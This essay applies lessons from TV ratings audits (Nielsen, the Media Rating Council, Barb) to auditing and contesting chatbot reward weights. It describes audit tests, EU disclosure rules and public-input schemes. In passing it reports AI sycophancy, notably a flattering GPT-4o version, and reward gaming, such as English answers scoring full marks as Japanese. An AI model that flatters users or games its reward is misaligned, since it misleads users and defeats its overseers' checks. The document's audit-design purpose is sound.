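During the Covid-19 pandemic, Nielsen cut back its visits to panel homes. In April 2021 the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television networks, asked for an independent audit. Nielsen declined, saying that the council's analysis was enough. According to TV Technology's *MRC*, 9,400 of the 40,000 panel homes had problems that would normally have kept them out of the ratings until Nielsen resolved them. When the council removed those homes from the February 2021 data, it found that Nielsen had understated total television use among people aged 18 to 49 by 2 to 6%.

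The council also noted that 93% of the major networks' commercial ratings for that age group changed by no more than 0.02 points. But for a programme with a rating of 0.5, a change of 0.02 points is 4% of the audience.

Nielsen asked for a pause in the accreditation process, but the council voted on 1 September 2021 to suspend accreditation of its national and local television services (Digital TV News, *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services*, 2021). The networks' association estimated that a separate failure to count viewing in bars and other places outside the home had cost $700 million in revenue. Nielsen neither confirmed nor disputed the figure. Its chief executive, David Kenny, told Fortune (2022) that the company should have been "more humble" in warning clients about what could go wrong.

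The council restored the national accreditation in April 2023, after 19 months and a further audit. Nielsen had promised to improve its estimates of homes that get television only through broadband, and to tell users more about how much its figures vary by chance. Next TV's *Nielsen’s National TV Ratings Service Regains Accreditation from MRC* reports that both promises were critical to the decision.

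Being refused accreditation or losing it has no legal effect. In 2004 the council refused to accredit Nielsen's people meters in local markets, and Nielsen introduced them in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that summer anyway. In 2005 a supporter of a U.S. Senate bill said it would compel Nielsen to accept the auditors' changes, but the process was still voluntary when Ivie testified in 2009. When the council revoked accreditation for radio diaries in seven markets in 2025, Nielsen told the trade press that its measurement "remains the currency", according to Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets*. A company can also withdraw from the process. The Media Rating Council (2025) revoked an accreditation covering Meta's controls on which posts appear near advertisements because Meta had done so.

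### An audit that changed the weights

Nielsen's current national service is closer to a composite objective than the old panel was. It merges data from set-top boxes, smart televisions, streaming services and panel homes, and uses models to guess who was watching. The council accredited it in January 2025. In the first half of that year, the reported audience aged 25 to 54 was on average more than 10% smaller than a year earlier.

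According to TV Technology's *MRC Raises Concerns About Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Television*, the council then set four conditions for Nielsen to keep its accreditation. Nielsen had to find an independent source for its population estimates, improve the model that assigned viewing to age groups, simplify its weighting to reduce random error, and recruit more people from under-represented groups, such as Spanish speakers. It had addressed all four concerns by May 2026, according to RBR+TVBR's *Nielsen National Big Data + Panel Retains MRC OK*.

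The Media Rating Council's audit of Nielsen is the best precedent for auditing an AI reward, because the auditors got the company to change its weighting without choosing the weights themselves. The case also shows why an auditor of a composite has to trace each signal back to its source. In October 2026 the council revoked or denied accreditation for Nielsen's portable meters in nearly two dozen markets. MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) notes that these meters had become an integral part of the national service's estimates of how many people watch together.

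### Scoring attention

Several firms sell advertisers a score for how much attention people pay to an advertisement. The score may combine time on screen, scrolling, eye movements, heart rate and survey answers. In November 2025 the council and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group, published guidelines for such products.

The guidelines by IAB and MRC (2025) require firms to distinguish what they observed from what a model inferred. A firm must show that each model suits its purpose, for example by checking that it predicts data held back during training. The firm must also retest the model on fresh observations at least once a year, and look for groups whose attention the model consistently overstates or understates. The guidelines suggest checking for signals that overlap so much that a model can't separate their effects. Artificial data may help test the software, but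 training data should come from real observations.

Similar rules cover how data is processed before it reaches the model. Throwing out extreme values is normal engineering practice, but it can remove data from large numbers of real people who behave unusually, so a firm needs evidence to justify it. Firms must disclose the variables and weights they use and measure how much their adjustments change the results. An auditor should recalculate the scores from the underlying records and test the firm's controls in several periods of the year.

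All this concerns whether the score measures attention. Under the guidelines, attention is not a measure of outcomes such as sales, and more of it may have diminishing or even negative effects. People may stare at an advertisement because it is confusing. The IAB's *Attention Measurement* page also warns marketers against treating attention as a currency.

Sceptics can also point out that vendors developed their scores separately, using incompatible methods, and that the guidelines don't prescribe a common set of weights. Two firms could therefore weight the same signals differently, each with evidence for its choice, and rank the same advertisements in opposite orders. Most of the 17 people listed as key contributors worked for companies in the business, such as Adelaide, Lumen Research and TVision. Independent audits are only "strongly encouraged", although a firm that wants accreditation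 must have one.

The guidelines make the scores easier to check, but they don't settle whether a single attention score is worth having. The rule most worth copying is that attention doesn't count as an outcome. A chatbot company could apply the same rule to hearts, treating them as evidence that people reacted warmly and requiring separate evidence that the answers helped.

### Six tests for an AI reward

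An auditor of an AI reward must check the measurement, as a ratings auditor does, and also check what happens when training pushes it up. There is no agreed procedure for this second check, but researchers have used most of the necessary tests separately. To combine them, an auditor would need the reward models and every reward's score for a large sample of answers, saved at several stages of training.

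The audit can begin with effective weights, which are each signal's share of the variance in the total. If training compares several answers to the same prompt, the auditor must measure variance within those groups. Suppose the designer gives hearts and accuracy equal weights, and the two are unrelated. Hearts have a standard deviation of 3 across all prompts, mostly because role-play attracts more of them than homework does, but only 0.5 among answers to the same prompt. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Hearts then account for 90% of the variance across prompts but only 20% of the variance that training uses. The auditor should repeat the calculation during training, because NVIDIA's experiments with length and correctness (2026) showed that a model can master one reward long before another.

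Next, the auditor removes one signal at a time. For a feed, the auditor recalculates the scores and counts how many of the top posts change. For a chatbot, the auditor has to train the model again without the signal. Meta's heart experiment (2025) included a test of this kind, in which one version gave hearts no weight.

Removing signals from the finished system can reveal problems that adding them separately misses. In the earlier example of two changes that favoured flattery only in combination, removing either one from the final version would have made the plain answer win again. But removing one signal at a time can miss a problem when two signals overlap. If comments and reshares both favour divisive posts, removing either may change little because the other still promotes them. The auditor should therefore also remove related signals together. This can take many extra training runs,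 such as 21 to remove six signals singly and in every pair.

A third test varies the weights to see which conclusions survive. The published results for Meta's three chatbots allow a simple version. Suppose that the only things that matter are helpfulness and hearts, and that one extra heart per 1,000 prompts is worth k points of helpfulness:

| Value of k | Best version |
|---|---|
| Below 0.72 | No weight on hearts |
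| 0.72 to 0.98 | Weight of 0.1 |
| Above 0.98 | Weight of 0.3 |

The small weight is the best version only within a narrow range of k, and even that depends on its 9.7% gain in hearts, which was very uncertain. If the true gain was 5% and the other figures were right, the small weight would not be best at any value of k. An auditor could report that the choice between no weight and a large one depends on how much the company values hearts, and that the case for a small weight is weak.

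The auditor should then compare scores on different traffic. When Meta's CharacterFlywheel team (2026) did this for version 12, one reward model scored that version above its predecessor and another didn't, and the live test supported the second. A wider check would separate scores by country, by language, and by whether users are new or long-standing. Facebook took months to discover that its formula reduced use in India. Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two reward models can share a fault.

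An auditor can find out what a reward model favours by making small changes to answers and scoring them again. For example, the auditor could add a farewell, some praise or an emoji to a thousand answers and measure the average change in score. Replacing true statements with false ones would show whether the model detects errors. Meta's heart model was bad at this. Such tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, but reading the highest-scoring answers can reveal others. In the *MO-GRPO* experiment (2025), for example, English sentences received almost full marks for readable Japanese.

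Finally, the company needs a measure it never optimises, such as expert judgements of a random sample of conversations or a survey sent weeks later. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o relied on user reactions, which had also supplied a reward, so they couldn't provide this check. The 1986 telephone survey provided one for the people meter because nobody bought or sold advertising on the survey's results.

A measure can stop being independent even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions and releases the one that scores highest on the held-out survey. The winner will score about 1.5 standard errors above the average by chance alone. If the company does this with every release, it is optimising the survey. It is safer to choose a version by other means and use the survey only to block a bad one. The company should also replace the survey after many such decisions.

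### What the law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) gives outsiders some of the access that such an audit needs. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article doesn't require numerical weights, so a platform can say that comments matter more than likes without disclosing whether a comment counts 2 or 30 times as much.

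Article 40 goes further, but only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Approved researchers can request data to study risks to society, and the Commission's 2025 rules give A/B test results as an example of such data. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These services must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the Act every year.

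Neither Article 27 nor Article 40 clearly covers the rewards used to train a chatbot. A chatbot that talks with users privately doesn't fit the Act's definition of an online platform, which is a service that publishes material its users supply. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, in which case Article 40 could apply but Article 27 would not.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents and give them to regulators on request. These documents must describe, among other things, what the model is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering reward weights, but the Act doesn't name them or require companies to publish them.

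In the United States, a group of academics and former platform staff has proposed stricter rules for feeds. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms publish their data sources and weights, their measures of long-term value to users, and the measures they use to judge product teams. Platforms would also have to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. The group supported the guidance as a whole, though not every member agreed with every part.

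The proposals cover recommender systems, but the rule on product teams would be especially useful for chatbots. Publishing the reward weights alone wouldn't have shown that OpenAI chose the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because it brought more return visits.

The 12-month experiments would be much more informative than a two-week test, but a year isn't always enough. In Facebook's two-year experiment without quality terms, an early gain in activity became a loss. If the change happened in the second year, a 12-month experiment would have missed it.

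The advertising industry is also moving toward disclosure. TV Technology's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* describes new standards for disclosing how an online auction scores bids, sets prices and changes over time. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) suggests questions for firms that use AI to measure audiences, including what they treat as "truth", how they choose training data and how they warn customers before updating a model. However, this guidance does not cover the use of audience measurements to train AI.

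### Would publishing the weights help people cheat?

Companies have a fair reason to keep some details secret. If spammers know that a feed gives a copied link 40 times the weight of a like, they can have a thousand fake accounts copy links to the posts they want to promote. After X published its weights, marketing firms quickly turned them into advice on how to post.

Secrecy works better against casual users than against professionals, because casual users have neither the time nor the data to work out the formula. Facebook didn't publish its weights in 2018, but political parties in several countries still noticed which posts did well and changed their tone. Secrecy can also give large publishers an advantage over small ones, because large publishers can test thousands of posts to work out the formula.

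The danger also depends on which weights the company publishes. Publishing the effective weights for different kinds of post would show the public what shapes the feed and prevent misunderstandings like the one over X's weight on reports. These weights would also give spammers less precise instructions than the nominal weights would, although someone who knew how much each signal varied could estimate the formula from them.

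Rules for detecting fake accounts are different, because publishing them would help people evade them and reveal little to ordinary users about the company's priorities. The Media Rating Council similarly requires firms to disclose their methods to customers but to guard against reverse engineering of their techniques for detecting fraudulent traffic.

The objection is weaker for chatbots. People who post on a feed compete to raise their own scores, whereas a chatbot's users don't write the answers being scored. An organised group could still leave hearts on answers that favoured a product or a political party, but it could try this without knowing the weight, because everyone can see the heart button. Protecting training methods from competitors is a stronger reason for secrecy. Confidential audits like the Media Rating Council's were designed for that problem. A company could let auditors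 see the full reward while publishing the effective weights and advance notice of any major change.

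## Who can contest the weights, and how?

An auditor can confirm that a company gives heart reactions a weight of 0.3 and that the number of heart reactions rises as the company claims. But people who care more about accurate answers than friendly ones may think 0.3 is too high, and an audit gives them no way to change it. Some American television viewers had a similar complaint in 2004, when Nielsen's new meters appeared to show that few people watched certain programmes made for Black audiences.

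### The dispute over local people meters

Nielsen had long used handwritten diaries to learn who watched local stations. It planned to replace them in the largest cities with the people meters it already used for its national ratings. In a February test, ratings fell sharply for some shows popular with Black viewers. Ratings for *The Parkers*, a comedy on UPN, fell 62%, according to Daily Research News.

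Several of these shows ran on stations owned by Fox, part of Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. Don't Count Us Out, a coalition mainly of Black and Latino advocacy organisations, argued that Nielsen had always undercounted their communities and that the meters would make this worse. It marched on New York's City Hall and sent recorded telephone messages to Black households, warning that their favourite shows could disappear. The messages didn't mention who was paying. The Los Angeles Times' *Political Opposites Costar in a TV Ratings Drama* reported that News Corporation, whose stations stood to lose tens of millions of dollars, was paying, and that the campaign cost an estimated $2 million to $5 million.

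Nielsen answered that the meters were accurate. Many Black viewers had moved to cable channels such as Black Entertainment Television (BET), whose ratings had risen sharply. BET supported the meters, but it also stood to gain from them.

Both sides quoted the Media Rating Council's audit of the New York service, so it did not settle the matter. The coalition's statement, carried by HispanicAd's *Los Angeles Times Discloses Details of ‘Secret Audit’* (2004), cited a leak showing that Nielsen had wrongly classified 1 in 14 viewers as Hispanic. MediaPost's *Nielsen* describes the company's summary, in which the auditors disagreed with Nielsen's records on ethnicity in 2 of 27 homes. Since 2 in 27 is about 1 in 14, the two sides were probably describing the same two homes. With so few homes, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

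Nielsen also said that Asian Americans were the only major ethnic group under-represented in its New York sample, and no Asian American organisation had joined the protests. The coalition's best evidence was about *faults*, when a household fails to report usable data, for example because someone has unplugged the meter or used it wrongly. The fault rate was 25% in African American households and 16% overall.

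Suppose a sample of 100 homes includes 20 Black homes, the same share as in the city. At those rates, 5 Black homes and 11 others have faults. If Nielsen leaves them out, 15 of the remaining 84 homes are Black, or 18% instead of 20%. Nielsen could give the 15 homes extra weight to restore the balance, but that wouldn't show what the missing five were watching.

The coalition was therefore right that a sample could look representative and still undercount Black viewers. But if the missing homes watched similar programmes to the others, the shortfall would lower the rating of a show with an entirely Black audience by only about 11%, which can't explain most of the 62% fall for *The Parkers*. Nielsen suggested that the campaign might have made households less cooperative, though it later conceded a problem with fault rates, as Next TV's *Activists Fault Nielsen Fault Rates* reported.

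The Media Rating Council's *New York Local People Meter Statement* (2004) took neither side completely. Its television committee declined to recommend accreditation, but called people meters superior to the existing method and condemned public campaigns by Nielsen's clients. Testimony in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act* (2005) gives the dates of each launch and decision:

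| City | Nielsen launched the service | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 June 2004 | Conditional accreditation, 29 October 2004 |
| Los Angeles | 8 July 2004 | Conditional accreditation, 19 August 2004 |
| Chicago | 5 August 2004 | Conditional accreditation, 1 October 2004 |
| San Francisco | 30 September 2004 | Full accreditation, 6 May 2005 |
| Philadelphia and Washington | 30 June 2005 | None by the hearing on 27 July 2005 |

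The hearing was about a bill to make accreditation compulsory. Nielsen argued that this would severely slow new technology, and BET opposed the bill too. But Nielsen told the senators it had agreed not to launch any more commercial services without an audit.

News Corporation ended its dispute with Nielsen in 2006 and signed an eight-year contract for its ratings, including those from the local people meters it had tried to stop. Nielsen promised about $50 million to improve response rates among young and minority viewers. The money would pay for coaches and extra field staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *News Corp., Nielsen end rift*, though Nielsen still denied that it had failed to count people. MediaPost noted that the coalition had by then been dormant for months.

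Napoli (2008), in *Audience Measurement and Media Policy*, asks whether the meters threatened diversity or whether companies invoked diversity to serve their commercial interests. There is evidence for both. The gap in fault rates was real, and Nielsen spent money on such problems. But the campaign wanted to delay the meters and keep the diaries, and the council found that the existing New York service had also deteriorated. Alex Nogales, whose National Hispanic Media Coalition had criticised Nielsen for years, told the Los Angeles Times that his side stood "shoulder to shoulder with Fox but for very different reasons".

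### Who has a seat

The Independent Task Force on Television Measurement's *Select Committee Report* (2005) found that the Media Rating Council's members were all buyers or sellers of airtime, so viewers had no vote. Companies with several subsidiaries could have several votes. In 2004, five media companies had 21 of the 92 votes, while all the advertising agencies together had 8. The task force proposed open voting, lower fees for small companies and non-voting seats for consumer groups.

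Nielsen had agreed to create the task force as a compromise with Congressman Charles Rangel, and the task force was reporting while Nielsen fought a bill that would have given the council power over the company. Even so, the task force's count of votes fairly describes who could object.

In Britain, the television industry owns the main ratings through a not-for-profit company called Barb. The BBC, ITV and the advertising agencies' trade body ran it from 1981. Three more broadcasters became co-owners in 1999, and advertisers have had a representative on the board since 2008 (Barb, 2017). Barb hires research firms to collect the data. Firms compete for such contracts every five or six years (Steuer and Zilberbrand, *Coming Together*, 2025).

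| | Nielsen in the United States | Barb in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the ratings | A private company | Broadcasters and the agencies' trade body |
| Who decides the method | The company, subject to voluntary audits | The joint board |
| How a broadcaster can object | Complain, vote against accreditation, sue or lobby Congress | Argue on the board, or seek a new supplier when the contract ends |
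| Seats for viewers | None | None |

A joint body gives broadcasters less reason to fight in public, because they can argue about the method before anyone adopts it, but reaching agreement can be slow. Steuer and Zilberbrand also estimate that measurement costs about 0.3% of advertising spending in Britain and closer to 2% in the United States. America's larger and more fragmented market may explain some of the difference, and they were arguing for a stronger joint committee.

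A joint body also has little power over companies that don't want to take part. In July 2025 Barb began reporting how many people watched 200 YouTube channels on television sets. The Media Leader's *Google hands cease-and-desist letter over YouTube measurement* reported that Barb stopped after Google, which owns YouTube, accused it of breaking the site's terms of service.

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions doesn't need buyers and sellers to accept its reward, so users have to look for other ways to object.

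### Controls over one's own feed

The most common control is a button such as "not interested". It gives the ranking system another signal but doesn't change the weights. If a user of X presses it on ten posts about football, X's model may predict that the user will reject the eleventh, but the company still decides how much that prediction counts.

Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested how well YouTube's feedback controls prevent unwanted recommendations in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the user's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterwards. Compared with sending nothing, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations,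 removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" prevented 11%.

The buttons therefore worked, but most of them didn't work very well. YouTube replied that it doesn't intend them to block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable aim, but a person who presses "not interested" could easily expect the button to do more.

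Users can also switch to another ranking system. A chronological feed removes the weights, and Bluesky lets people choose feeds built by outsiders. Switching doesn't change the default for everyone else, and few people seem to do it. After Twitter made its ranked timeline the default in 2016, it reported that only a low single-digit percentage of users had turned it off. The rest may have liked the ranking, or may never have looked for the setting.

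Some systems, such as Bonsai, let users adjust the weights directly. Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Putting Users in Control of their Recommendations*, let users of a film site change how much a film's popularity or age counted. Users preferred their adjusted lists over the original ones, and their settings differed so much that no single setting would have suited everyone.

Doing the same for a chatbot is harder, because its weights take effect during training. *Rewarded Soups* (Ramé et al., 2023) proposes training one copy of a model on each reward, then averaging the copies' internal parameters in whatever proportions a user chooses. A user who wanted more accuracy and less warmth could then get that mix without another training run. But the copies must start from the same model, and the user can choose only among rewards that the company has already built.

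Individual control can also strengthen impulses that people would like to resist. In Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model, a user acting on impulse would turn up the content that keeps them scrolling. Giving readers what they ask for can also narrow a feed. Milli and colleagues' re-ranking, for example, left fewer tweets from political opponents.

A platform could reduce the first problem by asking users about weights once a month on a settings page, instead of during a session, and by waiting until the next day to apply any request for more tempting content. This assumes that a request for less tempting content is the more considered one, which won't always be true. But otherwise the company usually chooses, and it may profit from the scrolling.

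### Asking the public about principles

Individual settings can't resolve questions about how a system should treat everyone. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how OpenAI's models should behave and compared their views with the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out the behaviour it wants. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements.

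This exercise changed the stated principles but not the weights. The difference matters because OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its guidelines against flattery. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". But OpenAI wrote the survey and chose which changes to adopt, so the respondents could only advise the company.

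*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project that took public input further into training. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers kept rules that had support across groups with different opinions. Anthropic then trained a model using an AI judge that applied those rules. The votes therefore shaped the reward, although nobody voted on a numerical weight.

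A sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate what a whole population thinks, but not what its smaller groups think. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of its members. If half of them object to a rule, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. The task force on Nielsen's meters faced the same problem and recommended including extra people of colour in the sample, according to TVWeek (2005). With 200 members instead of 20, the margin falls to about 7 points. The organisers can then give each of them a tenth of the usual weight when calculating the result for the whole population.

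### Letting people set the weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people affected by an algorithm build it. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations that need it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people.

Donors, volunteers, recipients and the charity's staff each created a model of their own priorities. Most did this by choosing repeatedly between two possible deliveries, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person cared about distance, poverty and other factors. When a donation arrives, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member then chooses a recipient from the top of the list.

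The participants thus decided how much longer a drive was worth making to serve a poorer neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues report that the process made the distribution of food fairer and exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. The researchers also asked the participants how much each group's vote should count, and they gave the charity's staff the largest share. Even weights chosen by participants therefore depend on earlier weights given to the participants themselves.

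A food charity is an easy case in some ways, because it can list the groups affected and everyone understands what a longer drive means. Few chatbot users could say how many hearts should make up for a point lost on an accuracy scale, but they could compare whole conversations with differently trained versions. Researchers could then estimate the weights from those choices, much as Lee and colleagues did with deliveries.

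Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers already combine the judgements of people who disagree, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. They want developers to use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Training with a rule chosen this way would change how much weight each person's judgement carries. Arrow's theorem implies that any rule for merging rankings will have faults, but the developer could at least choose which faults to accept.

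One fault matters especially when a group wants to influence the result. Suppose 100 people compare a plain answer with a flattering one, and 60 prefer the plain one. Now add a second flattering answer that everyone ranks just below the first:

| Answer | Ranking by 60 people | Ranking by 40 people | Borda points (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | First | Last | 120 |
| Flattering | Second | First | 140 |
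| Near-copy of the flattering answer | Last | Second | 40 |

The flattering answer now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Anyone who can add near-copies can exploit this, and a model that keeps writing flattering answers might produce the same result by accident. Some voting rules, such as ranked pairs, resist near-copies, but they don't help if an organised group supplies the voters instead of the answers.

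Users can influence a developer's decisions by protesting, even without a formal vote. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after many users protested. OpenAI heard mostly from the people most attached to the model, and much less from those who hadn't noticed the change or were glad of it.

Choosing participants at random makes a public exercise much harder to pack, and publishing who pays for a campaign helps others judge it. But a company that listened only to random samples would miss some real problems. A random sample of New Yorkers would probably never have mentioned fault rates, which received attention partly because News Corporation had money at stake. Organised groups are often good at finding problems that need investigating, while a random sample is a better guide to how much weight the public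 would give to each side.
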